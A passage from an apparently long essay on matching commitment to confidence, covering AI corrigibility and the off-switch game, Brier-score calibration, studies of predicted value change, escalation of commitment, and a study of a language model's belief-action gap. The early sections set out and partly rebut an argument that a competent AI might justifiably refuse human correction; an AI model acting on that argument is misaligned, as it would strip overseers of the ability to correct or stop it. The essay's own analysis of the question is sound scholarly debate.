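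Anthropic's main reason for wanting models to accept correction is that training is imperfect. A model could end up with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct such errors before they spread. The model might also be confident in its flawed values, and if it accepted correction only when it felt unsure, people couldn't correct them. Anthropic also wants the model to stay willing to accept correction when someone tries to argue it out of doing so.

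The off-switch figures show how this can make sense. Suppose that 100 models each have a credence of 0.99 that some action is good, but flaws in training mean that only 80 are right. Going by its own credence, each model should ignore a judge who errs 5 per cent of the time, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4. Someone who knew the success rate would use 0.8 instead, which makes acting worth 6 and waiting 7.5. The judge wrongly stops about 4 of the 80 good actions, but she stops about 19 of the 20 bad ones.

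A model given the success rate could treat it as higher-order evidence and lower its credence to 0.8. It would then accept correction for the ordinary reason. But a flaw in training might also affect how the model handles such evidence, so it is safer if its acceptance of correction doesn't depend on getting this calculation right. Similarly, on Holton's view of resolutions, people who expect to find a bad argument convincing can decide beforehand not to act on it.

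Anthropic accepts that Claude may object or decline to take part, as long as it doesn't actively undermine people with the proper authority when they try to stop or correct it. Anthropic also gives reasons for Claude to be cautious about acting alone. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, it may be unable to check claims or consult anyone, and someone may be deceiving it. Many copies can make the same mistake at once. A series of plausible steps can also lead to a harmful conclusion, which is more dangerous to act on than to discuss. The trustee made the same distinction when she kept her resolution about the money separate from her beliefs about B.

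This still requires some judgement from the model. Anthropic thinks one of the worst possible outcomes would be a group of people, possibly including its own employees, using AI to seize power illegitimately. So Claude has to judge whether the people correcting it have legitimate authority, and a model with flawed values could get this wrong too. But it is usually easier to tell whether an instruction comes through a company's official processes than to work out what is ultimately valuable, so it is better to rely on the model's judgement for the first question than for the second.

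### Competence and deference

According to an argument from December 2025, being good at philosophy conflicts with being fully aligned with human values. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about what they are. If moral realism is true, an AI system perhaps ought to serve the moral facts even where they conflict with what people want. If its real values are whatever it would endorse after reflection, they may differ from anyone else's. A system that takes these possibilities seriously can't be certain that it should do what people want. Training it to be certain might damage its philosophical reasoning. It might adopt whichever theory of ethics causes the least trouble, doubt everyone's values except its own, or learn to hide its doubts.

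The argument also applies to correction. People are not very good at philosophy or long-term strategy, so a more competent system would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important things. It is hard to see how the system could justify this to itself.

One reply is that nobody has to combine all these abilities in a single agent. Some systems could do philosophical research without acting on it, others could help institutions plan, and others could simply follow instructions. This might work, but keeping these roles separate would take discipline, since a system that can both reason and act is often more useful.

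The argument that certainty about alignment fits poorly with good philosophy seems right. But accepting correction doesn't require certainty. In the off-switch game, an agent that is less sure of its values has more reason to wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to aim for calibrated uncertainty about ethical theories and the nature of ethics. The conflict is therefore sharpest when a system has resolved its doubts and is right, and the people overseeing it are wrong. An outside observer can't distinguish that system from one that is equally confident but mistaken.

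The kind of correction also matters. A system ordered to stop can usually start again once people change their minds, so a wrong order to stop often causes only a delay. But if people wrongly order it to do something irreversible, the mistake may be permanent. The argument against deferring is therefore much stronger for orders to take irreversible actions, and Anthropic's text doesn't require Claude to carry out everything it is told to do. Delays can also do harm, as when patients go untreated, and they will become harder to justify if systems show that they judge better than the people overseeing them. Anthropic expects to give Claude more independence as methods for establishing trust improve.

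The trustee could similarly let two outsiders suspend any grant for a year, but not redirect the money. At a credence of 0.6, she can easily see why this is useful. If her credence later rises to 0.97, the off-switch calculation might favour dismissing them, because she now thinks they are more likely to be wrong than she is. She should first ask why her credence rose. If it rose because she spent twenty years writing reports in favour of A, her confidence is the kind of mistake she appointed the outsiders to catch.

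## How to tell whether commitment matches confidence

If the trustee's credence in A has reached 0.97 after twenty years of grants, that credence may be too high, or it may be about right but she has tied up more of the money than even 0.97 justifies. So she needs one test of whether her credences are accurate and another of whether her actions fit them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and Douven used in his coin simulations, rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. For rain forecasts, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so a perfect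 score is 0.

Suppose three forecasters cover the same ten days. Five mornings are cloudy, and it rains on four of those days. The other five are clear, and it rains on one.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given on cloudy days | Chance of rain given on clear days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Cora | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ada's forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows that it rains on half the days. Cora separates wet days from dry ones as well as Ben does, but scores 0.04 worse than him because she claims to be certain. She still scores better than Ada. So good calibration is not enough, since anyone can achieve it by always forecasting the overall average.

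The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If her credence is 0.6, she expects a score of 0.24 if she reports 0.6, 0.33 if she reports 0.9, and 0.4 if she reports 1. She expects to do best by reporting her actual credence, whatever it is.

The test needs many claims, because even a perfectly calibrated person who gives ten independent claims a credence of 0.6 each has about a one-in-six chance of seeing fewer than five turn out true. The trustee has only one account, A, and a credence of 0.6 in it could have been reasonable whether A is true or false. She will never find out which, because no event settles whether an account of value is true the way rain settles a forecast. So she has to test herself on other claims and judge how much the results reveal about her credence in A.

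### What can stand in for the answer

She could predict her own later judgements. A friend might choose forty cases she hasn't considered. For each, she would write down her immediate judgement and her credence that she will still hold it after reading the best argument on each side, talking to a supporter of B, and waiting a month. She can then calculate a Brier score for her forty predictions.

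This exercise measures how well she knows which of her judgements would survive reflection. That is close to what an anti-realist wants to know if she thinks a mistaken account is one she would reject on reflection, provided a month is long enough. For a realist the measure is less direct, since she might reflect carefully and become steadily more wrong. A dogmatist can also get a perfect score by predicting that she won't change her mind about anything and then not changing it. It would help if the friend also chose the arguments, and if other people went through the same reflection without knowing her first answers. If she predicts her own conclusions far better than theirs, the exercise may be measuring her stubbornness.

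The trustee can also check her credences without knowing the right answers. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect her credence to rise on average. When the trustee was waiting for an argument that might lower her credence from 0.6 to about 0.27, the larger chance of a smaller rise, to about 0.86, exactly offset the possible fall. If she could foresee an overall rise, she should have raised her credence already. So if her credences in many claims tend to shift in favour of whatever she is already funding, something other than evidence is probably moving them.

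The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that there is also a limit to how much her credence should move. If she squares each change and adds up the squares, the expected total is at most *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is her starting credence. From 0.6, the limit is 0.24. If her credence in A swung back and forth by 0.2 each year, she would pass this limit in the seventh year. She might exceed it on one claim by chance, but someone who regularly exceeds it is overreacting to what she hears. The check doesn't detect a person who never changes her mind, though.

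She could instead test the factual claims that support acting on A. The case for a pain clinic might depend on patients still being in less pain after a year, on the clinic keeping its staff, and on the hospital not cutting its own services in response. She can give each claim a credence and find out within a few years whether it was true. This can show that her plans are less likely to work than they seem. If the three claims are independent and she gives each a credence of 0.8, the chance that all are true is only about 0.51. Multiplying by her 0.6 credence in A gives 0.31, which is below the threshold of a third that she used for grants.

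But someone can be good at predicting how clinics will do and still be bad at judging what is valuable. The clinics' results don't settle whether A is true, and they bear on it only if her reason for believing it was partly factual. For example, a person might hold the experience account because she thinks people care only about how their lives feel, which psychologists can check.

History might supply a base rate for moral error. A person could list moral claims that educated people in 1850 thought beyond doubt, and count how many hardly anyone defends now. If a quarter have been abandoned, perhaps she should give her own moral certainties a credence nearer 0.75 than 0.99. But the count depends on who writes the list, because people remember the defence of slavery and forget the many dull claims that have survived, such as that parents should feed their children. Hardly anyone in 1850 recorded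 a credence, so there is little data for checking whether their confidence was justified. The count also treats present opinion as correct, so it measures how far people have changed their minds, which may include changes for the worse.

She could make the comparison fairer by separating claims that able people disputed at the time from those that nobody disputed. Slavery had many well-known opponents in 1850. A also has able opponents, so the record of disputed claims is the relevant one, and I expect it to be much worse.

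### Values people expect to keep

A person can also compare how much her values have changed with how much she expects them to change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate how important ten values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they thought they would ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of each age group with the reports of people ten years older. For example, they compared the changes 18-year-olds expected by age 28 with the changes 28-year-olds remembered since age 18.

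At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older reported having changed. The regression coefficient for predicting instead of remembering was −0.46, where 0 would mean no difference. The gap narrowed with age, but the coefficient was still −0.34 among people aged 50 and over. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people like their present values and want to keep them, or that they find change hard to imagine and so assume it is unlikely.

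The study did not follow anyone over time, so the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers checked this against a separate survey that had measured 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements correlated at 0.52. The corresponding figures were 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, where a higher figure means less change. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little, although the survey had used a different questionnaire. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the researchers did no such check for values.

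Jarrett also objects that people can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman is certain that in ten years tradition will matter to her either two points more or two points less, and thinks these equally likely. If she has to give one number, her best prediction is no change. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a related objection to another part of the research, which asked about people's best friends and their favourite foods, music, holidays and hobbies. As the writer David Berreby explains it, someone can expect to change and still correctly answer "the same" to each question. If each of the five answers has an independent 30 per cent chance of changing, "the same" is the best prediction for each, but there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will change.

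To get around this problem, Quoidbach and colleagues simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People still expected less change than they remembered. This is a fair reply about change in general, but the researchers didn't ask the same question about values.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, did follow the same people over time. They measured values and personality in 155 students a year apart and in 203 graduating students four months apart, and also gave the second group a quiz. Averaged over all the measures, the students predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than they went on to show, and remembered 0.51 less than they had shown. The gap between prediction and memory, which the 2013 study had measured, was only 0.18. The changes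 students failed to predict were mostly for the worse, and many who declined had expected to improve.

Some of this "actual" change was probably noise, because people who answer the same question twice give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed. A prediction made in the same sitting as the first answer contains less of this noise. The only measure that didn't show the general pattern was a ten-item personality questionnaire. It was also the more reliable of the two personality questionnaires when people retook them after two weeks. We would expect this if noise explained part of the result.

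Researchers disagree about whether people underestimate how much their satisfaction with life will change, even when they use the same data. Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of an American survey in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?* and concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. Busseri and Harris (2020) defended the original finding in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*. Values may also be more stable than other characteristics. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined surveys of 166,971 people in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* and found that the importance of religion changed less over the lifespan than any of the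 other 31 characteristics they measured on a scale. But this describes average importance at each age, which can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions.

The evidence for an illusion about values is therefore suggestive, and the size of the illusion is uncertain. The evidence gives the trustee a reason to distrust her feeling that she has finally settled her values, but no reason to lower her credence in A, since she can't tell which way her values will move. If she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she will abandon A within ten years, she should check that estimate against what she wrote about value ten years ago. Some of the change she finds will be learning and some will be drift, and only the learning counts in favour of keeping the money revocable.

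### Comparing one person's confidence with another's

The trustee may also have trouble conveying how confident she is in her 0.6. If she and an adviser both say they have "high confidence" that her credence in A should be at least 0.5, they may mean different things. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts face the same problem when they attach such phrases to their probabilities.

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes a common scale for confidence. People can already compare credences using urns. If two people each find an event exactly as likely as drawing red from an urn with 5 red balls and 15 blue ones, they both have a credence of 0.25 in it. To compare confidence, Hill keeps the proportion of red draws fixed and varies the number of draws. An urn holds 20 balls, each red or blue. Someone draws a ball 2*n* times, putting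 it back each time, and gets red *n* times. A person's confidence in some other judgement is the value of *n* at which she would be equally confident that the next ball has at least a 0.4 chance of being red.

If every possible mix of balls starts out equally likely, the probability that at least 8 of the 20 are red is about 0.68 after two draws, 0.81 after ten, and 0.996 after a hundred. The trustee might say her confidence matches ten draws, and her adviser might say a hundred. They would then know they disagree, although they had used the same words.

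The scale assumes that if a person's only information gives one claim objectively more weight of evidence than another, she should be more confident in the first. This is hard to dispute for urns. Hill leaves open whether people can always compare scales built from different kinds of evidence, and it is not obvious that anyone can compare ten years of moral argument with a number of draws. Philosophers read one another, so their arguments are not independent as draws are. The scale also shows only whether two people mean the same thing by their words. If the trustee claims a hundred draws' worth of confidence after an afternoon's reading, she is overconfident even though the adviser understands exactly what she means.

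### What a choice implies

The second test starts from what she does. She might choose an option that gains 1 if A is true and loses 9 if A is false. Under the threshold rule, this choice makes sense only if her credence in A is at least 0.9, which is the choice's implied credence. If she says her credence is 0.6, she is overcommitted by at least 0.3.

Refusals are informative too, because turning down an action makes sense only if her credence is no higher than the threshold.

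| Choice | Gain if A is true | Loss if A is false | Credence that would justify it | Compared with a stated 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a yearly grant | 2 | 1 | At least 0.33 | Fits |
| Signs the deed | 1 | 9 | At least 0.9 | Overcommitted by at least 0.3 |
| Refuses a one-year trial | 4 | 1 | At most 0.2 | Undercommitted by at least 0.4 |

Someone who signed the deed and refused the trial would be inconsistent whatever credence she stated, because signing requires a credence above 0.9 and refusing requires one below 0.2. Hill's decision model is more permissive, since under it a person can refuse when the low end of her credence range falls below the threshold. But the model also requires more confidence when more is at stake, so it couldn't justify signing the deed while refusing the lower-stakes trial.

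The implied credence depends on the figures for gain and loss, so she should set those before she decides. If she can't settle on figures, she can work out how large the loss could be for signing to still make sense. At a credence of 0.6 and a gain of 1, the loss can be no more than 1.5. She may not know whether permanently giving the money to the wrong purpose is 9 or 30 times as bad as the added security is good, but she can probably tell that it is more than 1.5 times as bad.

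She also has to account for her chance of finding out whether A is right. In the two-period example, an endowment that saved 1 in costs made sense at her credence of 0.6 as long as that chance was no more than 25 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, she needs a credence of 0.8. So signing the same endowment can match her stated credence or require one that is 0.2 higher, depending on how likely she thinks she is to find out.

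When she finds that her commitment exceeds her confidence, she can commit less or decide that she was more confident than she had said. The second is easier, particularly after she has signed. Unless she can point to evidence she had left out, she should keep her stated confidence and reduce the commitment.

### The way out and the reason to take it

Two choices with the same implied credence can still commit her to different degrees, because one may be easier to leave. So she should also record the cost of withdrawal, for instance as the share of the money she couldn't recover if she left within a year. With yearly grants she might lose a few per cent, to cover notice for the nurses, while with the deed she would lose nearly all of it.

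Suppose a clinic offers her a five-year contract that would save 3 units, but she would lose 10 by breaking it. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that A is false and, if it is, an even chance that she would find out in time, so the chance that she will want to leave is 0.2. The expected loss from leaving is 2, which is less than the 3 units saved, so the contract is worth signing. If she would lose 20 by breaking it, the expected loss would be 4 and the contract would not be worth signing. She should repeat the calculation every year, because the loss from leaving usually grows without anyone deciding that it should, as staff move house to work for a programme and patients come to depend on it.

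She can also work out how much evidence it would take to change her choice. A credence of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour of A. To lower her credence to the grant's threshold of a third, or odds of 1 to 2, the evidence would have to be three times as probable if A is false as if it is true. To raise it to the deed's threshold of 0.9, the evidence would have to be six times as probable if A is true as if it is false. She can use these figures to judge whether a particular argument should have changed her choice. If she agrees that some new evidence is five times as probable if A is false, but keeps making the same grants on the same terms, her commitment no longer depends on her credence.

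If she can't think of anything that would make her stop, that is a sign of lock-in, even if the money is free to move. A subtler failure is to name something that will never happen, such as every defender of A recanting. To guard against this, she can estimate how likely the evidence is to turn up in the next three years if A is false. If the probability is close to zero, she hasn't named a real test.

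### After bad news

People who have said what would make them stop may still carry on when it happens, especially if they made the original decision. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the organisational researcher Barry Staw, tested the effect of having made that decision. Business students played an executive who had to give one of two company divisions $10 million for research. They then learnt that the division they chose had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after learning that a previous executive had made the first.

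Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money on average, compared with roughly $9 million in the other conditions. Staw concluded that people escalate partly to justify their earlier decisions. A belief that struggling divisions need more help wouldn't explain the difference, because students who had inherited someone else's failure should have believed that too. Nor would greater faith in a division they had picked themselves, since students whose pick had done well gave it much less.

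Later results are mixed. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek reported little sign of escalation in seven comparisons, three of which were replications of Staw's experiment. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, covering several decades of research, found that people tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the first decision and when they had already spent more. The closely related sunk-cost effect was also replicated in 2014 by the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments in 36 samples of people. Participants said they were more inclined to go to a football match in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The effect was small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the choice was hypothetical.

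In 1997, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput looked for escalation outside the laboratory, using nine years of records from 132 Californian banks. Banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers left. This fits the idea that people are slow to admit their own mistakes, although a new manager also gains by blaming losses on the old one.

Continuing after bad news is sometimes right. The money the trustee has already spent is no reason to continue, but the cost of leaving is one, and a nearly finished clinic may need only a little more money to be useful. To separate past spending from good reasons to continue, she can imagine that she has just inherited all the grants from a stranger and ask which she would renew. She might do better still to ask someone who had no part in choosing the grants, since the banks made these judgments better when the managers really were new.

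### When beliefs have to be inferred

The trustee can state her credence, so anyone can compare it with what she does. For an artificial agent, researchers may have to infer both what it believes and what it values. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tried to do this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from 2025. The model moved through a 9 × 9 grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They compared the move the model made after reasoning with the one it made when forced to answer straight away.

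To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained small programs to read from its internal activations where it was, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. The programs gave a probability for each possible situation. To estimate its values, they assigned each situation a number, choosing the numbers that best explained the model's moves.

They could then work out how much value a move lost. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it is in one square and 0.4 that it is in another. Moving left is worth 10 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 0 and 5. Given its credences, the agent should expect 6 from moving left and 2 from moving right. If it moves right, it loses 4 in expected value by not acting on its belief, which Okcu and colleagues call the *belief-action gap*. An agent that knew which square it was in could expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4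 × 5 = 8, so perfect information would add 2 to the 6 expected from moving left.

| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost by not acting on the decoded belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs more closely, although those beliefs had become less precise. The gap between moves and beliefs also narrowed when the researchers used only decisions where every decoded answer was correct, and when they used only situations that weren't in the decoding programs' training data. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it had correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

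These figures are harder to interpret as evidence about the model. It could see the whole grid, so it may have had no real uncertainty about its position. The decoding programs identified its exact position in unfamiliar situations only 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. The rise in the value of information may therefore reflect information that the programs failed to read rather than information the model lacked. The answers about walls came from separate questions, so the model may not have used that information when it chose its move.

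The inferred values are weaker still, predicting only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Choosing at random among four moves would get 25 per cent, and always guessing the most common move may have beaten 29.2. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps of 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it are measured against different sets of values. The second set came from moves that were easier to predict, which could make the gap look smaller even if the model was no better at acting on its beliefs. The gap still narrowed when the researchers varied one setting of the value model, but that doesn't remove the problem. They acknowledge that their method recovers an inferred set of preferences and not the model's true values.

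Someone who saw only the trustee's actions would be in the same position. Her signature on the deed would fit either a credence of 0.9 and a loss of 9 or a credence of 0.6 and a loss of 1.5, and the observer could not tell which from the signature alone.
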